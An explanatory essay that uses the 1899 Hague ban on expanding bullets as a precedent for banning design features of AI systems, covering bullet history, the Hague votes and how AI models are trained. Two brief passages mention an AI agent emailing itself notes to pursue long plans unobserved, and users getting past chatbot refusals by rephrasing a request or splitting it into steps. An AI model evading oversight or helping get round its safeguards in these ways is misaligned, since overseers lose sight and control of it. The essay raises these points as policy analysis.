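# The 1899 Hague ban on expanding bullets as a precedent for banning specific design features of AI systems

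## What the 1899 declaration banned, and the question it raises for AI

The Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets, which lawyers cite as Declaration IV,3, is a short treaty of 29 July 1899, one of several agreements from an international peace conference in The Hague. Its operative sentence, in the English text of the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily*, commits the parties not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". The sentence gives as examples bullets with a hard envelope that leaves part of the core bare and bullets with cuts in the envelope. Apart from a one-line preamble, the rest covers which wars the promise applies to and how states ratify, join and leave.

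A rifle bullet usually has a soft lead core inside a jacket, or envelope, of harder metal. A jacket that closes over the nose, known as a full metal jacket, stops the lead from flattening easily. If the maker leaves the tip bare (a soft-point bullet), hollows it out (a hollow-point) or slits the jacket, the front of the bullet can spread when it strikes. According to *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), the bullet's surface area then grows very quickly, so it transfers much more of its energy to the body and causes a far worse wound, and it often lodges in the target instead of passing through.

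### One sentence, two descriptions

The declaration describes the banned bullets by what they do ("expand or flatten easily") and by how their envelope is made. In French, which lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets, 1899* lists as the only authentic language of the treaty, "telles que" ("such as") joins the two descriptions, so the envelope is only an example. A bullet with a complete envelope that still expanded easily, for a reason nobody had foreseen in 1899, would be banned even though it matched neither example.

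The opposite case, a bullet with a bare tip that keeps its shape in the body, is harder because the declaration does not settle whether it is banned. Read literally, "such as" puts every bullet with an incomplete jacket in the forbidden class, including this one. If the general description takes priority, the bullet is allowed because it does not expand or flatten.

The declaration also sets no measure of "easily", such as a striking speed, distance, test material or percentage of widening. Applying the general description therefore means firing the bullet into something like flesh and deciding how much spreading is too much. Applying the examples only requires looking at the bullet or, at most, sawing one in half, which probably gives them more practical weight than their grammar suggests.

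Later texts have treated the declaration's two descriptions of the banned bullets, by effect and by construction, as separable. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets* includes the examples of construction even in the treaty's title. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) restates the ban as a rule of customary law, the international law that binds states through general practice without a treaty. It identifies the bullets only as ones that expand or flatten easily, without mentioning the jacket. Commentators divide in a similar way. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) classes the declaration as a prohibition based on technical specifications for how bullets are constructed. The catalogue entry on lagen.nu presents it as an older rule against unnecessarily cruel wounds,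 applied to one particular bullet. Both readings seem fair, and the choice between them depends on whether a reader gives more weight to the bullet's construction or to its effect.

The parties also promised only not to use expanding bullets, which left them free under the declaration to manufacture, store and sell them. When Britain joined in 1907, the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) repeated the undertaking to abstain from use. A reciprocity clause confined even the ban on use to wars between the parties.

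### Four kinds of rule

To say what sort of precedent this is, it helps to separate four ways of writing a prohibition.

A **design-specific ban** forbids a way of building something, whatever it is used for. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 comes close to a pure case. Its parties renounce, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that is explosive or carries fulminating or inflammable substances (text reproduced by Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, 2026). Armies first wanted explosive bullets for blowing up cases of artillery ammunition and finding the range, as Trobec recounts. The Russian delegation argued for only a partial ban, but the conference chose a total ban below the weight limit, which covers bullets aimed at ammunition cases as well as those aimed at people. A comparable rule for AI might forbid developers to build a model that reasons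 in its internal numbers instead of in text that people can read.

An **effect-based rule** forbids a result, whatever means produce it. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions (text reproduced by the Case Matrix Network), prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Superfluous injury is injury beyond what it takes to put a soldier out of the fight. The article does not specify design features such as a projectile's jacket, explosive content or weight. For AI, an effect-based rule could forbid a company to run any system that tricks its users into serious financial loss. A prosecutor would have to prove the trick and the loss, but would not have to show how the system works.

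A **use restriction** forbids a thing in some settings and allows it in others. Taking law and practice together, expanding bullets are an example, because hunters and police forces use ammunition that armies may not fire at each other. AI companies already write such rules for their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes acceptable use policies and licences that prohibit certain harmful applications of a model but leave the model itself on sale.

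A **capability ban** forbids building or having anything that can do a certain kind of task. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied to any missile with that range, regardless of its engine or whether anyone meant to launch it. An AI version might forbid any model that can find new weaknesses in widely used encryption, even if its owner never used it for that.

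The Hague declaration mixes the first two of these, the design-specific ban and the effect-based rule. Its examples describe how a bullet is built, and its general class is defined by how a bullet behaves. The mixture leans slightly towards design, though, because spreading is a step towards the injury, not the injury itself. The declaration addresses suffering in its preamble, which invokes the sentiments of the St Petersburg Declaration. In Trobec's account, that earlier text treats disabling the enemy as sufficient and the useless aggravation of suffering as beyond the legitimate object of war. According to the Small Arms Defense Journal, the American delegate William Crozier argued for a purely effect-based wording in 1899 but lost.

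Discussion of AI, by contrast, tends not to focus on how systems are built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red lines, the boundaries that campaigners and some regulators want AI never to cross, as limits "expressed as capabilities, impact, or types of use". Those correspond to capability bans, effect-based rules and use restrictions. The definition does not include limits on construction. This may be because people find it hard to say which part of an AI system they would forbid, a difficulty that is easier to understand with a rough knowledge of how such systems are made.

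### How developers make an AI model

A cartridge specification lists the bullet's weight, the metal and thickness of its jacket, the powder charge and other features. Each is included because someone knows, at least roughly, what it contributes. An engineer can close the jacket over the bullet's nose by changing one line of the specification.

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a neural network, a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Text is converted into numbers, which pass through layers of simple units called neurons because they loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit combines what it receives from the previous layer and passes the result to the next. The adjustable numbers, called weights, set the strength of each connection between units, and large models have billions of them. With different weights, the same calculation would produce different text or nonsense.

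Training sets a model's weights. In a language model, the weights start out more or less random, and the basic task is to predict the next fragment of an existing text. The training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next fragment, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the prediction, and moves the weight a tiny distance in that direction. It then repeats the process with another passage. In this first stage, called pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or answers in mathematics and programming that a checker can confirm. Many recent models also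 learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Developers don't write instructions into a language model for translating Portuguese or finding a bug in a program. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening. A gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and get a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works.

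Inspecting a finished model rarely reveals a component that a rule could name the way the 1899 declaration names the jacket, because each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. The same OpenAI researchers tried to train models with a simpler internal structure. They forced the vast majority of the weights to zero, which left each neuron only a few dozen connections, and then looked for the smallest set of connections that could still do a given task. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that had opened it. They found a circuit for this with a handful of parts. It still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

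That is about as close as anyone has come to a parts list for a language model, and the part it describes matches quotation marks. The models in the experiment were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and much of even these small models remained unexplained. Among models of the same size, those with more zeros were also less capable.

Developers therefore learn much of what a model can do by trying it out. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they test models "to learn what they can do before we release them". A cartridge maker test-fires its products to check them against a specification, but no such specification exists for most of a model's abilities.

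AI systems do have design features. Developers choose the arrangement of the layers, the training data, what to reward, and whether the model writes out its reasoning. They also decide what to attach to the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include filters on inputs and outputs, a memory, a web browser, and software that lets the model plan and act with little supervision. A legislator could name any of these in a statute. But while a surgeon in the 1890s could look at a wound and a bullet and suspect that the bullet's jacket was the cause, the knowledge needed to link an AI design choice to a harm is usually missing.

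### Removing a harm or moving it

When does forbidding one feature remove a harm, and when does it only move the harm elsewhere?

Part of the answer depends on substitution, which means using a design the rule does not mention to produce the effect the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a law forbade AI agents to keep a memory file between tasks, out of worry that they would pursue long plans unobserved. A developer could delete the file and let the agent email notes to itself, and the agent could still pursue those plans. Safeguards on ordinary chatbots already have a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users who meet a refusal can sometimes still get the harmful output by rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps. A design-specific ban works better where the forbidden feature is the only practical route to the harm, or where the other routes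 are expensive or easy to spot.

The other part depends on separability, or how far a feature can be removed without losing the system's useful functions. An army that switches to bullets with a closed jacket still has working rifles. In AI, the same skill can be both useful and dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that write functional code and also help create malware. If nobody can remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, a ban on the feature also bans much of what people wanted the system for, and those bound by it have a strong reason to resist it or look for a substitute.

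Compliance with a ban does not by itself show whether the ban has prevented the harm it was aimed at. Coupland and Loye knew of allegations that states had broken the 1899 declaration but of no proven case, and they accepted that the treaty could be called effective in that sense. They also found that following its strict wording does not always prevent the very large bullet wounds it was apparently meant to prevent.

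## How rifle bullets changed and why expansion became avoidable

For most of the nineteenth century, no army could have obeyed a rule against bullets that flatten easily. Military rifles fired bare, soft lead, which flattens when it hits bone and often when it hits only flesh. The 1899 ban was practical because armies had switched in the previous dozen years or so to a bullet that usually kept its shape, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with wounds.

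### From the Minié bullet to the Martini-Henry

The Minié bullet, which European armies adopted around 1850, was a pointed piece of soft lead with a hollow base. It was slightly narrower than the barrel, so a soldier could push it down the muzzle quickly. When the rifle fired, gas from the powder forced the base outwards into the rifling, the spiral grooves that spin a bullet and keep it flying point first. The lead had to be soft for this to work, and its softness also made the wounds terrible. According to *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* (Abbenhuis, 2026), commentators in the Crimean War called these bullets "angels of death". Abbenhuis thinks their effects helped to inspire the first Geneva Convention of 1864.

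Britain's Enfield muzzle-loader fired a .577-inch lead bullet. In the 1860s Britain converted the Enfield into a breech-loader called the Snider, and the designers wanted a lighter and better balanced bullet for it. According to the South African Military History Society, they achieved this partly by punching a cavity in the nose and closing the lead over it. This gave Britain a hollow-nosed military bullet three decades before the ban, although the designers were trying to improve speed and accuracy. In the body the nose collapsed and the lead spread, causing a devastating wound. Other governments did not object. The Snider bullet's cavity held only air, so the St Petersburg Declaration, which covered explosive and incendiary charges, did not apply to it.

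The Martini-Henry, which replaced the Snider from 1871, fired a smaller .45-inch lead bullet that flew faster and made a similar wound. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth (2022), in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, conclude that expansion was not very innovative when the British came back to it in the 1890s. A ban on easily flattened bullets in 1871 would have taken away the ordinary ammunition of the British army, and probably of every other large army, so it is hard to imagine governments signing it.

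### Why armies put a jacket on the bullet

The American army surgeon L. A. La Garde tested the new ammunition for his government. According to his *Gunshot Wounds by the Old and New Armaments* (1902), armies wanted more shots per minute, but soldiers were already carrying as much weight as they could, so gunmakers made the bullet narrower and lighter. Because black powder residue fouled the narrower barrel more easily, they switched to smokeless powder, which left little residue and also drove the bullet faster. At the higher speed the bullet began to tumble in flight, and gunmakers steadied it by tightening the rifling from one turn in 22 inches to one turn in 10.

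Soft lead could not follow such a sharp twist. The grooves tore the bullet's surface, so it slid through the barrel without spinning properly, and the torn lead clogged the grooves for the next shot. A jacket of copper, German silver or steel gripped the rifling and solved the problem. A soldier could now carry nearly twice as many cartridges for the same weight.

France came first in 1886 with the Lebel rifle, which fired an 8 mm bullet at over 2,000 feet per second. Britain followed in 1889 with the .303-inch Lee-Metford, though it took the steps in a slightly different order. The first .303 cartridge combined a jacketed bullet with black powder, according to Andrew's *Over a Century of Service*, and smokeless powder arrived shortly afterwards. The jacket served the same purpose. La Garde wrote that armies had acquired the jacket "rather by accident than design", and that nobody had set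 out to invent a humane bullet.

The jacketed bullet proved more humane in many cases. La Garde fired old and new bullets into ten cadavers and later compared the results with wounds from the Cuban campaign of 1898. The jacketed bullet made small holes and rarely broke up, and its wounds seldom led to the loss of a limb. La Garde put the death rate from lung wounds at 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the American Civil War, but surgeons had adopted antisepsis in between, and La Garde considered that the greater influence on gunshot wounds. The improvement also depended on distance. At very close range, both bullets did about the same "explosive" damage, and the jacketed one caused it out to 350 yards, compared with about 200 for the lead one.

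French writers called the new projectile the *balle humanitaire*, or humanitarian bullet. Some doctors were less impressed, because a bullet that passes cleanly through one man can go on to hit the man behind (Garibian 2022, *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*). Still, manufacturers could now give armies long range, accuracy and light ammunition without making bullets that expanded.

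### Energy carried and energy left behind

A moving bullet's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, or E = ½mv². Because the speed is squared, a light bullet can carry as much energy as a heavy one if it flies fast enough. The South African Military History Society gives weights and speeds for the Martini-Henry bullet and for the Mark II, the fully jacketed .303 that British troops carried from the early 1890s. In metric units the calculation runs:

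- Martini-Henry: 484 grains (31.4 g) at 1,350 feet per second (411 m/s). ½ × 0.0314 × 411² ≈ 2,650 joules.
- .303 Mark II: 212 grains (13.7 g) at nearly 2,000 feet per second (610 m/s). ½ × 0.0137 × 610² ≈ 2,550 joules.

The Society's own figures give the .303 slightly more energy, 2,010 foot-pounds against 1,940, which would require a speed a little above 2,000 feet per second. The gap is about 4 per cent either way. On energy alone, the two bullets should have been equally good at stopping a man.

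What injures the body, though, is mostly the energy that the bullet gives up inside it. That equals ½m(v₁² − v₂²), where v₁ is the speed going in and v₂ the speed coming out. Suppose the Martini-Henry bullet flattens and stops. Its exit speed is zero and it leaves all 2,650 joules behind. Suppose the Mark II goes through flesh and comes out at 520 m/s. It still carries about 1,850 joules, which it takes into the hillside, and it has left only about 700 in the man. (The exit speed is made up for illustration, and at any real fighting distance both bullets would arrive with less energy than they had at the muzzle.)

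The lead bullet slows more because it pushes against more tissue. Even before it flattens, a .45-inch bullet has more than twice the frontal area of a .303, and if it then spreads to double its width, that area quadruples.

Surgeons saw the results in the Greco-Turkish War of 1897. That December, *Annotations*, in the journal *The Hospital*, reported a talk by a Mr Davis, who had operated in Greece. Most of the bullets surgeons removed were from Martini rifles. They never found one from the small-calibre Mauser, although Mauser bullets had passed through many soldiers without incapacitating them.

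A bullet's energy is only a rough guide to the damage it does, because the damage also depends on what the bullet hits. Arthur Keith and Hugh Rigby of the London Hospital fired service and expanding bullets into a cadaver whose tissues held about as much fluid as a living body's. According to *High Velocity Bullets*, an 1899 summary of their work, a jacketed bullet meets so little resistance in soft flesh that it can do little damage there. If it strikes bone, it drives the fragments through the surrounding tissue, and then the type of bullet hardly matters. Fluid-filled parts of the body, such as the head, can burst when hit by any fast bullet, though a flat-nosed one has a stronger effect. Fouty, Champion and Sykes warned in *Dum-dums, Hollow-points, and Devastators* (1988) that the energy formula had led people to concentrate on speed, when a change in the bullet's design could markedly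 change the wound.

The jacket makes the most difference in flesh wounds that miss bone and vital organs, the kind British officers began to complain about in 1895.

### What went wrong at Chitral

That year a British force marched to relieve a besieged fort at Chitral, near what is now the Afghan border. Its soldiers found that men they had hit kept charging, sometimes up to the muzzles of the rifles. Some walked away and later recovered completely. *Wounds by Small Projectiles* (*The Hospital*, 1898) repeats the case of a Chitrali who came into a British field hospital to have his wounds dressed after five Lee-Metford bullets had passed through him. The troops, who were used to the Snider and the Martini-Henry, lost confidence in the new rifle.

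The army collected medical evidence. In April 1895 Surgeon-Captain Hathaway examined a prisoner whom six riflemen had executed at short range with Lee-Metfords. Garibian quotes the findings, which describe clean, punched-out wounds and bones that were drilled rather than fractured. In July the army asked medical officers of the relief force for reports. Surgeon-Lieutenant Gould thought the rifle excellent in every respect but one, because he questioned whether it would "stop a rush".

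The doctors in these reports examined only men whom the bullet had failed to kill, because the Chitralis carried off their dead, as the head of the British ordnance factories acknowledged at the time. Such a sample would make any bullet look weaker than it was. The execution avoids this problem but is a single case. The evidence supports the claim that the Mark II often went through flesh without disabling a man, but it is not enough to estimate how frequently this happened.

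British officers also gave a racial explanation, writing that "savages" and "Asiatics" felt less pain than Europeans and that stopping them therefore took a more destructive bullet. Their evidence was poor. Mauser bullets had also failed to incapacitate some European soldiers in the Greek war, and in Cuba La Garde saw scores of Americans walk to hospital with trifling injuries. La Garde did find that wounded Americans nearly always went to the rear at once, so men may well have reacted differently in different armies. But the small wounds had a mechanical cause and appeared wherever armies used the new bullets.

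Chitral also shows that expansion was harder for some armies to give up than for others. An army that wanted range and accuracy could give it up easily, but the British in India wanted a bullet that would stop a charging man at close quarters, and the larger wound served that purpose.

### The dum-dum and the British marks

Hunters in India had already had the same problem with jacketed bullets, and a General Tweedie had patented a solution with slits in the jacket and bare lead at the tip. The Indian Army did not want to infringe the patent. Neville Bertie-Clay, of the ammunition factory at Dum Dum near Calcutta, found a simpler solution, which was to shorten the jacket at the nose of the ordinary Mark II bullet. His team tested the new bullet on two bullocks while a surgeon recorded the injuries.

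Writers disagree about which bullet to call the dum-dum. Many use the name for every expanding .303, and Abbenhuis applies it to British bullets in both India and Sudan. Strictly, it refers to Bertie-Clay's soft-point, officially the Mark II Special or Mark II*. Andrew and the South African Military History Society both use the name this way, and the 1899 summary of Keith and Rigby's work distinguished the bare-nosed dum-dum from the hollow-nosed Mark IV. The Marks III, IV and V came from the War Office in Britain, which had tested six soft-point and hollow-point designs of its own in 1896 and 1897.

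| Bullet | Nose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark II (1893) | Full metal jacket | Standard round that troops distrusted after Chitral |
| Mark II Special, the dum-dum | 1 mm of jacket removed, baring a circle of lead 4 mm across | Troops used it in the Tirah campaign on the North-West Frontier in 1897 |
| Mark III | Hollow point | The army withdrew it almost at once because of production problems |
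| Mark IV (February 1898) | Hole three-eighths of an inch deep | Some bullets left their jackets in the barrel |
| Mark V (October 1899) | As Mark IV, with 2 per cent antimony to harden the lead | Replaced the Mark IV |

Andrew dates the Mark IV to February 1899, but British troops fired it at Omdurman in September 1898. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, George Wyndham, the Under Secretary of State for War, said it had been the service bullet since February 1898. Andrew's date for the Mark III, October 1898, is therefore probably a year late as well. Heat and pressure sometimes squirted the Mark IV's soft core out through its hollow nose, leaving the jacket stuck in the barrel. If the soldier did not notice, the next shot could burst the rifle.

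In the Tirah campaign, the dum-dum bullet caused the severe wounds its makers intended. At close range, a hit to a limb almost always led to amputation, and hits to the head or body were generally fatal. Beyond about 400 yards the effect faded, until the wounds resembled those from the ordinary Mark II bullet.

British officials said they had only restored the wound that earlier rifles used to make. In April 1898, according to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that the dum-dum was "nothing like so severe" as previous bullets. The comparison with the older Snider rifle seems fair, and the physics supports it. But the Snider's designers had no fast, accurate bullet that did not spread. By 1898 every British soldier with a Lee-Metford could fire one, so wounds like the Snider's had become avoidable.

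The campaign in Sudan showed how easily soldiers could reverse the choice. General Gatacre was short of expanding ammunition, so he had 2,800 men a day file the points off Mark II bullets, using lengths of railway rail as anvils. They altered 80,000 rounds a day out of a stock of three million. The filed bullets worked at close range at the battle of Atbara in April 1898, but their square tips made the cartridges prone to jam between the magazine and the breech during rapid fire.

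Omdurman, five months later, is much weaker evidence about expanding bullets than its reputation might suggest. An army doctor, Major Mathias, found a young man there who had been hit by two Mark IV bullets. One entered above the knee through a very small hole and shattered the joint, the other shattered the shoulder, and neither came out. The damage may not have been due to expansion, because both bullets had struck bone, where Keith and Rigby found that a jacketed bullet could be just as destructive. The South African Military History Society also notes that the Sudanese never came within 800 yards of the British lines, twice the distance at which the effect of expansion had largely disappeared. It suspects that the Mark IV was a disappointment.

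### The Tübingen experiments

Paul von Bruns, professor of surgery at Tübingen and surgeon-general of the Württemberg army, tested lead-tipped bullets by firing them into live animals and human corpses. He described the results as explosive, and in April 1898 he told the German Society of Surgeons that dum-dum bullets were "brutally inhumane". The society then asked the German government to seek an international agreement allowing only fully jacketed bullets in war.

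The British surgeon Alexander Ogston replied that Bruns had not tested the dum-dum. According to Garibian's summary of the objection, Bruns had used a Mauser-type bullet with the jacket stripped back a centimetre from the tip. Ogston put the bare part of a real dum-dum at 2 or 3 millimetres, and Andrew puts it at 1. A bullet with more bare lead spreads sooner and further, so the wounds in the German tests were likely to be worse than any that British troops had inflicted.

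Accounts differ over whether Bruns ever fired British ammunition. Andrew says the tests used only altered German military bullets and soft-point hunting rounds, while the South African Military History Society says they included the Mark IV. Bruns published on both the dum-dum and the Mark IV, so Andrew is probably describing the first set of experiments, on the dum-dum, with the Mark IV tested in a later set. Andrew adds that Bruns ran no controls in which he fired ordinary jacketed bullets into similar targets.

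Ogston shot cadavers with genuine dum-dums, Mark IVs and Mauser hunting bullets, and his results cast doubt on the German ones. But he admitted that it was hard to hit the same part of different bodies, and Andrew suspects political bias on both sides. Keith and Rigby, who were also British, sided with Ogston. They could not reproduce the wounds in Bruns's illustrations, and they blamed the difference on the exaggerated bullets and the dried-out legs used as targets.

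These points do not refute the basic charge against the dum-dum. Ogston's criticism concerned how much worse the wounds were, and Keith and Rigby themselves found that bursting effects were much more marked with a flat-nosed bullet like the dum-dum than with a jacketed one. Their paper appeared in *The Lancet* on 2 December 1899, four months after the Hague conference adopted the ban.

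## How the ban was adopted at The Hague

The delegates who banned expanding bullets at The Hague in 1899 took the ban's reasoning and legal form from the St Petersburg agreement of 1868, in which many of the same governments had given up a different kind of rifle bullet.

### The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868

In 1863 the Russian army introduced an explosive bullet for snipers to blow up enemy ammunition wagons. The first version exploded only when it struck something hard, such as a wooden case, but later ones could explode in a man or a horse. Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Switzerland developed their own. Russia issued only ten to each soldier and regulated their use. Its government still doubted that soldiers in combat would save them for wagons, and in May 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed an international agreement.

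Prussia wanted to widen the talks to other weapons, but Britain objected. Its ambassador openly argued that limits on military technology would weaken Britain more than its rivals, because the British army was smaller than that of any other great power while British wealth and inventive talent were probably unsurpassed. In the end the conference banned only explosive and inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, a limit meant to separate rifle bullets from artillery shells. The limit was well above the weight of a rifle bullet, since the Martini-Henry bullet of a few years later weighed about 31 grammes.

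The preamble set out the wider principle that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object and are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. Explosive bullets violated this principle because most people assumed that any bullet would put a soldier out of the fight, which made the extra burns and tearing pointless.

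Governments gave up little by accepting the declaration. No army had built its tactics around explosive bullets, and explosive artillery shells stayed legal. Britain signed only after securing a reciprocity clause, which meant the ban did not apply in its wars against Asian and African peoples who were not parties. The Geneva Convention of 1864, on the care of the wounded, had no explicit clause of this kind. The reciprocity clause is hard to reconcile with a belief that the wounds were intolerable whoever suffered them.

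At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed extending the ban to soft lead bullets because they tended to expand in flesh. The Prussian delegate pointed out that most continental armies used soft lead and that replacing it would be too expensive, and the proposal went no further. By 1899 the switch to jacketed bullets had removed that objection.

### A conference about the cost of guns

Tsar Nicholas II's call for the Hague conference grew out of concern about the cost of artillery, not about bullets. Germany and Austria-Hungary had acquired quick-firing field guns, and Russia, already spending about 4.4 per cent of its net national product on its forces, would struggle to pay for its own. The war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested a deal with Austria-Hungary to put off the expense. Russia could not easily leave out Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, and the plan grew into a general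 invitation.

The Russian programme had eight points, according to the encyclopaedia article *Hague Conferences*. The first half proposed to freeze the size and budgets of armed forces and to ban weapons more advanced than those in use. The second half dealt with the laws of war. Delegates from 26 states met from 18 May to 29 July 1899 in a royal palace, which the *Final Act of the International Peace Conference* calls the House in the Wood.

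The conference did not adopt the proposed freeze. Holls (1900), an American delegate, records in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that every member of the group examining it, except the Russian Colonel Gilinsky, thought a five-year limit on troop numbers too difficult. The conference agreed unanimously that lighter military burdens were "greatly to be desired" but left the matter to governments.

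By the time that group reported, on 30 June, a military sub-committee had already voted on particular weapons, with these results:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new high explosives in shells | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| No mining (bursting) shells for field artillery | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| No field guns better than the best already in use | 0 | All the rest | 2 |
| No new type of rifle for five years | 10 | 3 | 8 |
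| No automatic rifles | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| No expanding bullets | 19 | 1 | 1 |

The ban on mining shells lost by one vote. Russia was the only great power among the ten states in favour. On field guns, Russia wanted to let armies with older guns catch up with the best. The French delegate objected that this would push those armies into new spending, when the aim was to save money. Russia abstained on its own proposal because its delegate, Gilinsky, thought the discussion had changed its meaning.

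Gilinsky first proposed that no state should change its type of rifle for an agreed period. The Italian delegate objected that existing rifles differed a good deal, and the Austro-Hungarian delegate said that even a slight improvement might change a rifle's type. The Russians then offered exact limits, including a calibre of at least 6.5 millimetres, a muzzle velocity of at most 720 metres per second and no more than 25 shots a minute. Colonel von Schwarzhoff of Germany replied that six governments would have to change the rifles they already had, and that velocity depended partly on the powder, which the delegates had just voted unanimously to leave unrestricted. The delegates rejected the limits by 14 votes to 4. The Dutch then suggested keeping existing types for five years while allowing improvements, and von Schwarzhoff asked how anyone would tell an improvement from a new type. Ten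 delegations voted for the last version of this plan, but eight abstained, five of them because they lacked instructions, and the sub-committee made no recommendation.

The vote on automatic rifles is the most telling, because no army had yet adopted one. According to Holls, the American delegate William Crozier took it as a fair example of how governments treated improvements that were known but not yet in service. No great power except Russia would accept a restriction that touched military efficiency, and only France among the others abstained. (Japan abstained too, but this count evidently leaves it out of the great powers.)

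Besides expanding bullets, the conference banned two other weapons. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons was to last only five years. Crozier had proposed the time limit, arguing that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful yet but might improve. Captain Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed the ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas, partly because nobody yet had a practical one to judge. Neither ban made an army give up weapons it already had. But a ban on automatic rifles would not have done so either, so governments seem to have also considered how much they were likely to want a weapon later.

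The expanding bullet does not fit this pattern. The British army had it in service and valued it, and the conference banned it anyway.

### Three votes on bullets

The Russian programme for the conference did not include bullets. Colonel Künzli of Switzerland asked the military sub-committee whether it should forbid projectiles that made wounds worse, such as the dum-dum. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands said that his government had instructed him to demand a formal ban. Sir John Ardagh, the head of British military intelligence, answered that the dum-dum was an ordinary projectile. Künzli and Gilinsky each brought a draft, and the delegates adopted Gilinsky's with an amendment by General Mounier of France.

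The sub-committee passed the ban on 31 May by 19 votes to 1. Britain voted against it, and Austria-Hungary, which had just proposed a broader text, abstained. The Americans had said they expected their government to agree, and they presumably voted yes.

Ardagh defended the British vote by claiming that a "civilised" soldier goes for treatment when a small bullet hits him, while a "savage" keeps charging. He said such a man would cut off your head before you could explain that he was breaking the rules of the Hague conference. Arthur Raffalovich of Russia replied that both were men and deserved the same treatment. The Belgian chairman, Auguste Beernaert, said he believed the sub-committee agreed with Raffalovich.

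The full committee approved the ban on 22 June by 20 votes to 2, with Portugal abstaining. The United States had by then joined Britain in opposing it, mainly because Crozier wanted to forbid cruel wounds rather than a particular bullet design. Holls describes an attempt at compromise on 8 July, when Jonkheer van Karnebeek, the Dutch delegate who was writing the committee's report, met the British at the Hotel des Indes, but they could not agree on a text.

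The full conference voted on 21 July. Delegates first voted 17 to 8 against putting Crozier's alternative ahead of the committee's text, and 20 to 5 against sending the question back to the committee. They then passed the ban by 22 votes to 2. Britain and the United States opposed it, Portugal abstained again, and Luxembourg did not vote. The May vote was in the sub-committee, though some later summaries wrongly date the 22 to 2 vote to May.

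Holls complained that the American text never came to a vote, which seemed to an American like an elementary breach of procedure. But he conceded that it would probably have lost.

### Public outrage and its limits

To explain why this proposal succeeded when the others failed, Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth emphasise humanitarian feeling and outrage in the press. In the chapter *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, Abbenhuis (2026) traces the dum-dum "hysteria" of the 1890s to earlier arguments about the supposedly humanitarian jacketed bullet, which the British then altered to make its wounds worse.

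There is good evidence that the public was paying attention. Reports of the wounds in Sudan had caused an outcry, and the German surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch used Bruns's experiments at Tübingen in an appeal to the delegates. The conference tried to work in secret, with little success. Hansard records that on 5 June, five days after the sub-committee's vote, the Irish MP John Dillon asked whether the British delegates would oppose the ban in the full conference. Arthur Balfour, answering for the government in the Commons, said that the proceedings were secret. By 27 June, according to Hansard, Dillon knew that the committee had condemned the bullet "with only two dissentients". When Balfour again declined to discuss it, Dillon pointed out that the delegates were now letting the newspapers print summaries.

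Outrage probably explains how a subject missing from the Tsar's programme reached the conference in its first weeks. It explains less well why the delegates singled out this weapon, a question Abbenhuis also raises. Bursting shells maimed men too, and the sub-committee had just declined to ban them. That September, in an editorial reprinted as *1899*, William Conant Church told American officers that the delegates were hypocrites. He repeated an English writer's claim that Russia's own fully jacketed bullet turned over in the body and left an exit wound two or three inches wide. Church gave no test results for this, and he was angrily defending the dum-dum, but his complaint that the delegates were being selective was reasonable.

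Supporters of the humanitarian case also set limits on it. Esmarch thought expanding bullets "perhaps, excusable" against "fanatical barbarians" but objected to their use in European wars. According to Holls, van Karnebeek privately reassured the British that the ban would still let them use such bullets in "savage warfare". This differed greatly from what Raffalovich had said in the sub-committee, but van Karnebeek was trying to win a signature and may have said whatever seemed likely to help.

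### A ban that cost only Britain

Another explanation is that few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets, so the other powers could achieve a success in arms limitation while giving up almost nothing. Those that resented British power could also enjoy embarrassing Britain. Russia had already revised its programme partly in the hope of isolating Britain.

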